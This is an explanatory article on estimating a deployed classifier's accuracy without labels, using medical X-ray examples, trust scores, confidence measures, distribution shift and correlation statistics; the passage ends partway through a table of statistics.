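# Whether a classifier's trust scores can stand in for accuracy on unlabelled live data

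## Measuring accuracy when live predictions have no labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, one might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia", "other disease" and "healthy". Most classifiers learn from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. Accuracy is the share of a classifier's predictions that match the labels.

Before release, developers validate the finished classifier by running it on labelled examples they have set aside and measuring its accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels. Once the classifier is in use, they often can't measure accuracy this way because the labels are missing. A hospital, for example, has the X-ray and the prediction, but the confirmed diagnosis may take weeks or never arrive. Many monitoring systems therefore track a trust score, a number attached to each prediction that expresses how far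 one should rely on it. Their operators assume that when trust scores fall, accuracy has fallen too. Whether they are right depends on how the scores relate to accuracy and on what has changed since validation.

### Why the labels are missing

Some live predictions do get labels, but only after a delay. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Staff could check a prediction that a patient would need intensive care within 24 to 72 hours. Sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days, 30-day outcomes took 7 to 30 days, and confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. All four systems had passed validation and nobody changed them afterwards, yet their performance drifted. For the system that worked from scans, the chance of ranking a patient with a bad outcome above a patient without one fell from 0.86 at validation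 to 0.79 after the sixth month. A hospital that relies on labels can't detect such a decline until they arrive.

Other labels take too much work to produce. To check software that detects bleeding in the brain, radiologists have to annotate scans by hand, which *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes as laborious. If they had to annotate every scan, the software would save them little time.

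Labels are most awkward when acting on a correct prediction prevents the predicted outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that clinicians can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patient stays uninfected and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record, so the model's measured performance gets worse as it helps more patients. Clinicians could withhold the model's output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy there, but once the model is part of normal care, this may leave those patients worse off.

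The problem extends well beyond medicine. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) assumes that the operator has the trained detector, the training data and a stream of new echoes, but generally cannot observe what produced each echo. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) add the example of predicting reoffending, where the truth emerges much later. Forecasts of tomorrow's share prices are easier to check because the outcome is known within a day.

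Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of non-federal US acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% said they did so for all or most models. This could include monitoring that never compares predictions with labels. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came with a plan for surveillance after release. The FDA acknowledges in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods do not predict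 how devices will behave in a changing clinic.

### Scores, source data and live data

From here on, a score means any number attached to a single prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. The most common score is the classifier's confidence. The last layer of a neural network typically produces one number per class, and a function called softmax converts these into positive values that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. If an X-ray yields 0.86 for pneumonia, 0.09 for other disease and 0.05 for healthy, the classifier predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.86.

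A trust score of 0.86 means an 86% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its chances of being right. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) caution in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the two commonly differ.

Source data are labelled data from the distribution on which developers trained and validated the classifier. Live data, which research papers usually call target data, are the unlabelled inputs the classifier receives in use. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often each combination of an input *x* and its label *y* occurs. A distribution shift is any difference in *p*(*x*, *y*) between the source data and the live data. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that if the classifier stays fixed and the surrounding software works, only a distribution shift can cause a lasting change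 in performance.

One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a label given the input, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of inputs within one class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes. In the hypothetical examples, the X-ray classifier is used at a new hospital.

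| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* \| *x*) | Patients are older, but any given image points to the same diagnosis as before |
| Label shift | the class proportions, *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* \| *y*) | Pneumonia is three times as common, but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | the probability of a label given the input, *p*(*y* \| *x*) | nothing need stay the same; *p*(*x*) may | Radiologists use a stricter definition of pneumonia, so some images get a different label |

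Label shift also changes what an image implies. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, when a disease produces the same symptoms as before but a person with those symptoms is more likely to have it. Suppose a cloudy patch appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient whose X-ray shows the patch has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If 30% have it, the probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Label shift therefore usually alters *p*(*y* | *x*) as well, so strictly defined, it overlaps with concept shift. Concept shift is clearest when people change the rule for assigning labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness.

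Whether to expect label shift or covariate shift depends partly on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) links label shift to tasks that infer a cause from its effects, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Covariate shift is associated with tasks that predict an effect from its cause. The source of the labels can determine the causal direction. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of the same skin lesion photographs labelled in two ways. If the label is a biopsy result, it stands for the disease that produced the lesion's appearance, so the task runs from effect to cause. If the label is a doctor's visual rating, the image produced the label, so the task runs from cause to effect.

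Moving a classifier between hospitals tends to cause several kinds of data shift at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), whose test covered 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, became a standard reference for performance that differs between hospitals. In a smaller, more recent study, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested breast-lesion classifiers trained at Duke University on images from Emory University and the vendor iCAD. GE machines produced 63 of Duke's 78 test images, while Hologic machines produced all 103 of Emory's. Patients' ages also differed. The area under the curve for malignancy, which measures how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, fell by 0.12 on average. The samples were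 small and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Disease prevalence is often the most obvious difference between sites, and it can vary drastically, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*.

### Three questions about a live classifier

Pouget and colleagues separate three questions that people often treat as one because they use the same scores to answer all three. A radiologist looking at one scan wants to know whether the classifier's prediction is right. The head of the department wants to know how accurate the classifier was on last month's scans. The safety officer has to decide whether accuracy has fallen below the limit at which the hospital should stop using the classifier.

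The radiologist needs scores that rank likely errors below likely successes, so that doctors know which scans to check. Their absolute values matter little. Research on selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its score is high enough, addresses this need.

The department head needs the classifier's accuracy as a percentage, which has to be estimated without labels. Kivimäki and colleagues call this task unsupervised accuracy estimation, and it has become its own research field. The benchmark *ODP-Bench* (2025), for example, compares ten estimation methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

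The safety officer needs a yes or a no. Pouget and colleagues call a classifier suitable for a batch of live data if

accuracy on live data ≥ accuracy on source data − *m*

where *m* is the largest drop the user will accept. With a validated accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, the limit is 75%. Since nobody can compute the left-hand side without labels, their test works from scores and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

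Trust scores that answer one of these questions well may fail on another. If a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, its average confidence equals its accuracy. That satisfies the department head but doesn't help the radiologist choose which scans to check. Scores that rank every correct prediction above every wrong one but are 20 points too high would help the radiologist, but they would give the department head a badly inflated accuracy figure. For the safety officer, an estimate with an error of four points is good enough when true accuracy is 60% but useless when it is 76%.

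The safety officer's question is often replaced by an easier one, whether the data have changed, which can be answered from the inputs alone. Kivimäki and colleagues note that practitioners have long watched for changes in the data in the hope of detecting changes in performance, and have retrained classifiers needlessly when performance had not changed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore require that a monitor raise no alarm when the data shift but the classifier still performs well. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show that a monitor can detect a change that has no effect on performance. They altered chest X-ray classifiers' internal representation of the images in directions that the final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places,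 yet a monitor on the internal representation raised the alarm in all six trials. Dolin and colleagues accordingly want separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, finds that most work on shift detection does not assess the effect on performance.

### What "trust score" refers to

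"Trust score" has at least three meanings. In the narrow sense, it is a method that Jiang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). Their score is the distance from the input to the nearest class that the classifier did not predict, divided by the distance to the class that it did predict. A high score means that the input lies among training examples of the predicted class. Jiang and colleagues proposed it mainly for judging single predictions, but they also listed monitoring live classifiers among its uses.

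*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) defines a trust score more broadly, as any function that ranks pairs of input and label in the same order as the true probability of the label given the input. The paper uses trust scores to find wrong labels in training data. If the classifier's prediction takes the place of the label, a trust score ranks predictions by their chance of being right. No practical score fully meets this definition, because the order must be correct for every pair.

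Vendors of commercial monitoring software use the term "trust score" even more loosely. Fiddler sells "Trust Scores" that rate the output of language models for safety, toxicity, faithfulness to a given text, relevance and more. Few of these scores estimate whether a prediction is correct, and a higher score is not always better. A higher safety score means more risk, while a higher faithfulness score often means better factual accuracy.

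From here on, "trust score" means only the 2018 distance ratio. "Score" is the general term, and "confidence" is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts.

### A running example

Suppose a hospital buys the X-ray classifier described above (the numbers here are invented). The developers validated it on 1,000 labelled X-rays. It got 800 right, an accuracy of 80%, and its average confidence across all 1,000 was 86%. The 80% is itself an estimate, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% margin of about 2.5 points either way.

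The hospital then runs the classifier on 10,000 X-rays of its own. No labels exist for them yet.

| | Source data (validation) | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of X-rays | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average confidence | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy | 80% | unknown |

The live average of 79% is close to the validated accuracy of 80%, but it measures confidence, so the match does not show that little has changed. Average confidence has fallen seven points since validation, and on the validation data, the only data with labels, it was six points above accuracy. The hospital does not know whether its patients are older than the developers' patients, whether pneumonia is more common among them, or whether its radiologists would label the same images differently. It still needs to estimate how many of the 10,000 predictions are correct.

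## The nearest-neighbour trust score and other scores for single predictions

So far the hospital in the running example has had only the classifier's confidence to rely on. Jiang and colleagues note that a higher confidence does not always mean a higher chance of being right, even after calibration. Their trust score does not use confidence. Computing it requires only labelled training examples and the classifier's predicted class, so it also works for a bought-in classifier whose inner workings are secret. The hospital would still need the vendor's training X-rays, or labelled X-rays of its own.

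### How the trust score works

The first step cleans the training data, one class at a time. For each training example, the program measures the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same class. Jiang and colleagues set *k* to 10. A large distance means the example lies in a sparse region and may be an outlier. The program drops the fraction α of examples with the largest distances. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining examples the class's high-density set. They chose α by cross-validation, trying several values on held-back parts of the training data.

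The second step computes the distance ratio for a new input *x*:

trust score = (distance from *x* to the nearest other class) / (distance from *x* to the predicted class)

The distance to a class is the distance to the nearest example in its high-density set. Suppose a new X-ray lies 2 units from the nearest pneumonia X-ray, 3 units from the nearest X-ray showing another disease and 5 units from the nearest healthy one. If the classifier predicts pneumonia, the trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. If it predicts "healthy", the nearest other class is pneumonia and the trust score is 2/5 = 0.4.

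Without the cleaning step, a single stray example can change the score. Suppose one training X-ray labelled "healthy" lies far from all the other healthy ones and only 1 unit from the new image. If it stays in, a prediction of pneumonia scores 1/2 = 0.5 instead of 1.5.

A score of 1 means that the two distances are equal, according to *TrustScores*, Seldon's documentation for a software version of the method. If the score is above 1, the nearest remaining training example belongs to the predicted class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, would make the same prediction. The trust score therefore measures how strongly such a classifier agrees or disagrees with the one in use.

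A nearest-neighbour trust score depends on how the program measures distance. Seldon warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when the input features have very different scales. If a patient record holds body temperature in degrees and a blood count in the thousands, differences in blood count determine almost every distance. For images, the program can compare raw pixels or the values in one of the neural network's internal layers, and the two methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

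### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem that compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label for a given input. No classifier can have a higher accuracy. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The inputs of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the data, and the share of noise is smaller than the fraction α that the cleaning step removes.
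- The dense region of each class has a reasonably clear edge and is nowhere extremely thin.
- Every class has some chance of occurring, and the training set is large enough.
- If *x* is closer to the dense region of class A than to that of class B by a clear margin, then A is the more probable label for *x*. "A clear margin" means that the first distance divided by the second is below 1 − γ, for some fixed number γ.

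Under these assumptions, a low enough trust score implies with high probability that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a high enough score implies that it agrees. If γ is 0.2 and the training set is large enough that errors in estimating the dense regions are negligible, a score below 0.8 is low enough and a score above 1/0.8 = 1.25 is high enough. For scores between 0.8 and 1.25, the theorem guarantees neither agreement nor disagreement.

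The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which comes close to assuming that distance reveals the label. This assumption can fail when one class is rare. An X-ray may look slightly more like a rare disease than a common one but still be more likely to show the common one, because more patients have it. The distance to the nearest example doesn't reflect how often each disease occurs.

Even where all the assumptions hold, a classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. In the earlier example, 47% of patients whose X-ray shows a cloudy patch have pneumonia. If the patch is the only evidence, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "no pneumonia" for all of them and is wrong 47% of the time. The theorem may justify a high trust score for a classifier that makes the same predictions, but its accuracy on these patients is 53%. A classifier that predicts "pneumonia"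 for all of them always disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and its accuracy is 47%. Even if we knew for certain whether a classifier agreed with the Bayes-optimal one, that would tell us only whether its accuracy on these patients was 53% or 47%.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the trust score can predict misclassification, only that it can predict when the classifier is making "an unreasonable decision". *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) adds the missing condition: agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier helps to identify correct predictions if that classifier itself has a low error. A low error is plausible for clear photographs of cats and lorries, but much less plausible for a forecast of which patients will need intensive care, where two patients with identical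 records can have different outcomes.

### Where the trust score beat confidence

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small datasets from UCI, a public archive of benchmark data, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression as the classifiers. In each run they used half the data to build the trust score and the other half to test it. They sorted the test predictions by score, then measured what share of the highest-scoring ones were right and what share of the lowest-scoring ones were wrong. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence on both measures. It also beat a simpler ratio that compared the distances to the two nearest classes without using the classifier's prediction.

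The trust score's advantage over confidence depended on how good the classifier was. When Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits for longer, its accuracy rose and the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

They then moved to larger image datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 99.07% |
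| SVHN | house numbers | 10 | 95.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 100 | 70.48% |

Here they skipped the cleaning step and measured distances in the later layers of each network. In one version, they first compressed a layer to 20 dimensions. The trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence on the first three datasets, and they describe CIFAR-100 as "essentially a negative result". The CIFAR-100 network made far more mistakes than the others, which left the most room for a better score, so high accuracy cannot explain that failure. The number of examples per class may have contributed, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

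The theory gives a reason to expect the trust score to work less well in high dimensions. The theorem relies on a good estimate of each class's dense region, and one term in the bound on that estimate's error shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/(2*d*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Halving this term requires 2<sup>2*d*</sup> times as many examples, which is 16 times as many when *d* is 2 and about a trillion times as many when *d* is 20.

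Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. *TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) uses the fact that the cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. One layer that Jiang and colleagues used has 512 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.044. Random points at distance 1 from the centre are then nearly all between 1.35 and 1.48 apart, so the ratio of two such distances is close to 1 whatever the classifier predicts. Real images are not random points, and a trained network pulls images of the same class together, but the example shows how little a distance ratio may vary.

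The trust score may still add something to confidence on large image datasets. Kaur and colleagues used the two together to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard method reached 90% overall but missed that target by an average of 7.2 percentage points within individual classes. Adjusting the lists by confidence and trust score reduced this gap to 6.0 points, but the average list grew from 4 labels to 22. On one of their other datasets, the gap grew slightly.

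### Confidence, entropy and newer scores

Confidence uses only the largest softmax output, while entropy uses all of them. Entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the output for class *i*. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally, so a low entropy indicates a more certain prediction. Logits are the network's outputs before softmax, and a third score, the logit margin, is the difference between the two largest. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the largest softmax output to the second largest.

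With two classes, all three scores put predictions in the same order. With three or more, they can disagree:

| Softmax outputs | Confidence | Entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

Confidence ranks these two predictions as equally reliable. Entropy ranks the first as more reliable because the classifier gives one class almost no probability, while the logit margin ranks the second as more reliable because the predicted class's logit is well above the next highest.

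Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, compared scores of this kind on ImageNet using CLIP, a network that matches images to text. They evaluated each score using a curve of the error rate against the share of predictions kept, scaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than random. Confidence got 0.54 and the logit margin 0.25. They also tested a new distance score, which is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest training examples the classifier got wrong, minus the logarithm of the distance to the nearest ones it got right. The new score got 0.23.

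Heng and Soh regard the 2018 trust score as ineffective on high-dimensional images, yet their own score is also a ratio of two distances, with a logarithm applied. The main difference is that theirs compares distances to correctly and incorrectly classified examples, while the trust score compares distances to different classes. Comparing correct with incorrect examples made a large difference, since an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance in the same network scored only 0.64. Distance can therefore be useful in high dimensions. However, the gain did not carry over to text. On Amazon product reviews, the new score and confidence were almost level, at 0.374 and 0.368.

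Harikumar and Rana proposed a different score called TRUST, which is easy to confuse with the 2018 trust score. An optimisation procedure changes an image as little as possible while pushing the network's probability for the class it originally predicted towards 1. They treat the altered image as the nearest typical example of that class. The TRUST score is the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the original and altered images. If the original was already typical, the two representations point in nearly the same direction and the score is close to 1.

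On CIFAR-10, a network with an overall accuracy of 92.1% was right on all of the 20% of images with the highest TRUST scores, and on 98.2% of the top 80%. Harikumar and Rana compared this with the entropy of predictions averaged over 50 runs of a network with dropout, which switches off random units in each run. That network was right on 98.2% of the 20% of images with the lowest entropy. But it was a different network with a lower overall accuracy, 89.0%, so part of the gap may come from the network rather than the score.

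Four other baselines combined confidence or entropy with a second signal. Accuracy on their top 20% of images was between 91.3% and 92.7%, barely different from the network's overall accuracy. These rankings were surprisingly weak, and the baselines did not include plain confidence on the same network. A fairer test used a single network trained with LogitNorm, which limits overconfidence. Ranking images by TRUST raised accuracy on the top 80% from 98.5% to 99.2%. The gain is small, and computing the score can take several seconds per image.

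Harikumar and Rana also report a link between TRUST scores and accuracy across whole datasets. They added noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images and changed their brightness. For each altered set, they measured how far the distribution of TRUST scores had moved from that of the training set, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this distance grew.

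This is the most encouraging result so far for the hospital, because the hospital can compute the distance without labels. But the evidence comes from one network and mostly from artificial damage to one set of images. To convert the distance into a loss of accuracy, the hospital would also need the slope of the line, which it can learn only from several shifted datasets with labels. The distance also doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell, so it would grow even if the live X-rays were clearer than the training ones and the scores went up.

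### Why a ranking does not give an accuracy

Most of the tests above measure how well the scores rank predictions. Jiang and colleagues say they were interested in the relative order of the scores, not their absolute values. A ranking suits the radiologist, but the head of department cannot work out the classifier's accuracy from it.

One reason is that the numbers behind a ranking are arbitrary. Any increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm, changes every score but leaves their order alone. Heng and Soh use this to show that if one score is the best possible for deciding which predictions to keep, every increasing transformation of it is equally good. The average score, by contrast, depends on the transformation. Here are four invented trust scores from source data and four from live data, with their averages on three scales:

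| | Trust scores *t* | Average of *t* | Average of log<sub>2</sub> *t* | Average of *t*/(1 + *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Live data | 0.5, 1, 1, 8 | 2.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The average trust score rises from source to live data, while the averages on the other two scales fall. A hospital that tracked the average trust score would conclude that the classifier had become more reliable, and one that tracked the average logarithm would conclude the opposite. Comparing the rankings would not reveal which conclusion is right, because all three scales rank the eight predictions identically.

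The values in the last column lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't probabilities. Using *t*²/(1 + *t*²) would also give values between 0 and 1 in the same order, but with different averages. A few X-rays that are almost identical to training images can also dominate the average of the raw trust scores, because the distance in the denominator is close to zero and makes their scores very large.

The only trust score value with a fixed meaning is 1. The share of scores above 1 is how often the classifier agrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not the same as its accuracy. If both make the same mistakes, they can agree on 95% of X-rays and be right on far fewer.

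A prediction's place in the ranking also doesn't determine its chance of being right. Harikumar and Rana evaluated TRUST on CAMELYON-17, a set of breast cancer tissue images, using a network trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. The network was right on 93.5% of the images ranked in the top 20%, compared with 100% of the top 20% on CIFAR-10.

Confidence at least comes in the right unit, although one can take its values literally only if the classifier is calibrated.

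### Setting a threshold from the source error

One way to estimate accuracy from scores that only rank predictions is to set a threshold using labelled source data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, did this for both the trust score and confidence. They chose a threshold so that the share of source test examples scoring below it equalled the classifier's error rate on those examples. On new data, they flagged every prediction below the threshold as an error.

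In the running example, the classifier got 200 of the 1,000 validation X-rays wrong. The hospital sorts these X-rays by trust score and sets the threshold between the 200th and 201st lowest scores, say at 1.3. If 2,700 of the 10,000 live X-rays then score below 1.3, the estimated accuracy is 73%. An increasing transformation of the scores no longer changes the estimate, because the threshold moves with them. Chen and colleagues used the thresholds only to find individual errors. Average thresholded confidence is based on counting the predictions below the threshold in this way, with confidence as the score.

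The threshold gets the number of errors right on the source data without necessarily finding the right ones. Perhaps only 110 of the 200 flagged X-rays are real errors. The other 90 are false alarms, and they exactly offset the 90 errors that the threshold missed. In general:

flagged predictions = errors + false alarms − missed errors

On live data, the last two terms may not cancel. If the 2,700 flagged X-rays include 1,000 false alarms and another 1,600 errors are not flagged, the classifier has made 3,300 errors. Its true accuracy is 67%, and the estimate is six points too high.

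Chen and colleagues measured how well the thresholds picked out errors after a distribution shift, using 59 pairs of training and test datasets and two network designs. Their measure, F1, combines the share of flagged predictions that are wrong with the share of wrong predictions that are flagged, and a perfect result is 1. It tends to be higher when errors are common, so it is best to compare the two scores within a row:

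| Test data | Confidence, first design | Trust score, first design | Confidence, second design | Trust score, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from a different collection | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.485 | 0.484 |
| Office objects in a different setting | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.584 | 0.559 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.550 | 0.568 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.741 | 0.737 |
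| Amazon reviews of other products | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.218 | 0.237 |

The trust score did better than confidence in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five. In a further test on digits, it did better with five of six network designs. Neither score found errors reliably, and most values in the table are below 0.6. An accuracy estimate based on these thresholds would be close to the truth only if the many false alarms and missed errors happened to cancel out.

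## What it means for a score to correlate with accuracy, and how that is tested

The hospital can estimate accuracy by counting the predictions on either side of a threshold, but it also needs a reason to trust that estimate. The usual reason is evidence that the score "correlates with accuracy". Researchers use this phrase for three different relationships, depending on what they treat as one data point.

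### Predictions, test sets and classifiers as data points

| One data point | What researchers compare | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A single prediction | its score and whether it was right | Which X-rays should a radiologist check? |
| A test set, always with the same classifier | the average score and the accuracy | Was the classifier less accurate in March than in February? |
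| A classifier, always on the same test set | the average score and the accuracy | Which vendor's classifier would be most accurate at this hospital? |

Live monitoring needs a correlation across test sets, because the hospital's classifier stays fixed while the X-rays change. Evidence of a correlation across predictions or across classifiers is no substitute. Here are two invented months:

| | Accuracy | Score of every correct prediction | Score of every wrong prediction | Average score |
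|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 80% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| March | 60% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one, both within each month and across the two months. Yet the average score rises while accuracy falls by 20 points. The same numbers could describe two classifiers on one test set, and a hospital that chose the higher average score would get the less accurate classifier.

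Average scores can also follow accuracy perfectly when the individual scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers two questions ten times each. It gets one question right nine times, and all ten answers score 1. It gets the other right once, and all ten answers score 0. The average score shows which question the model handles better, but the individual scores can't show which answers to either question are wrong. The same would be true of two batches of X-rays with these scores and accuracies. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship between groups also holds for the individuals within them.

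Trust scores can correlate with accuracy across classifiers without showing which of a classifier's predictions are right. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two classifiers that forecast share prices. Classifier A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Classifier B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. B's average confidence is 0.48, so ranking the two by average confidence correctly puts A first. But an investor can use only B's confidence to choose which forecasts to act on. Among real image classifiers, accuracy also seems largely unrelated to how well a model gives its correct predictions higher confidence than its wrong ones. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022)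 reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between the two across 484 models.

The best evidence on how correlation across test sets differs from correlation across classifiers comes from *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve measures in both settings. One was average energy, based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. For a single network, DenseNet, average energy correlated closely with accuracy across 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, with an R² of 0.976 (1 would be a perfect straight line). Across a large pool of networks, its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.31 on heavily blurred ImageNet images and −0.23 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs. A likely reason is that energy has no common scale across networks. Adding 5 to all of a network's logits raises the logarithm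 by 5 but leaves its softmax outputs, and so its predictions, unchanged.

A score can rank classifiers correctly and still fail to track changes in one classifier's accuracy over time. For example, if classifiers are in the same order of accuracy on source data as on live data, source accuracy ranks them perfectly. But a fixed classifier's source accuracy is the same every month, so it can't be used to detect a change in live accuracy.

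Even when a score has been tested in the right way, the result for one classifier may not hold for another. On the 95 corrupted ImageNet sets, the R² between average confidence and accuracy was 0.970 for a vision transformer and 0.543 for ConvNeXt. The hospital would need test results for its own classifier.

### Measuring how well a score ranks predictions

The most common statistic for single predictions is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

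AUROC = P(*s*<sub>right</sub> > *s*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(*s*<sub>right</sub> = *s*<sub>wrong</sub>)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the correct prediction scores higher in five of the six pairs of correct and wrong predictions, so the AUROC is 0.83. The breast-lesion study mentioned earlier used the same statistic to compare malignant with benign lesions rather than correct with wrong predictions. A classifier can do well on that test even if its confidence does little to reveal its mistakes.

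AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, since language models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale. Like any measure of ranking, AUROC doesn't show how accurate a classifier is, as in the share-price example, where classifier B has an AUROC of 1 and classifier A has an AUROC of 0.5.

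Pooling several groups can make the AUROC misleadingly high. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the AUROC is 0.5 for each question separately but 0.9 when all twenty answers are pooled. A hospital that pooled an easy month with a hard one could get a similar result, so it should compute the AUROC within each month.

Some researchers instead compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the score and a variable that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that transforming the scores can change this correlation even when their order stays the same. The choice of statistic can also decide which score looks better. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, one of the paper's new scores detected errors with an AUROC of 89%, against 73% for entropy. But entropy had the higher Pearson correlation (0.68 against 0.50) with log loss, a penalty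 that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability.

### Measuring how well estimates follow accuracy

For test sets or classifiers, each data point has an estimate *e*<sub>i</sub> and a true accuracy *a*<sub>i</sub>. With *n* data points, the usual statistics are:

| Statistic | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, *r* | Σ(*e*<sub>i</sub> − *ē*)(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*) / √[Σ(*e*<sub>i</sub> − *ē*)² · Σ(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*)²] | how close the points are to a straight line, from −1 to 1 |
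| R² of the fitted line | *r*² | the share of the variation in accuracy that the best-fitting line accounts for |
| Spearman rank correlation, ρ | 1 − 6Σ*d*<sub>i</sub>² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks and there are no ties | how far the two orderings agree, from −1 to 1 |
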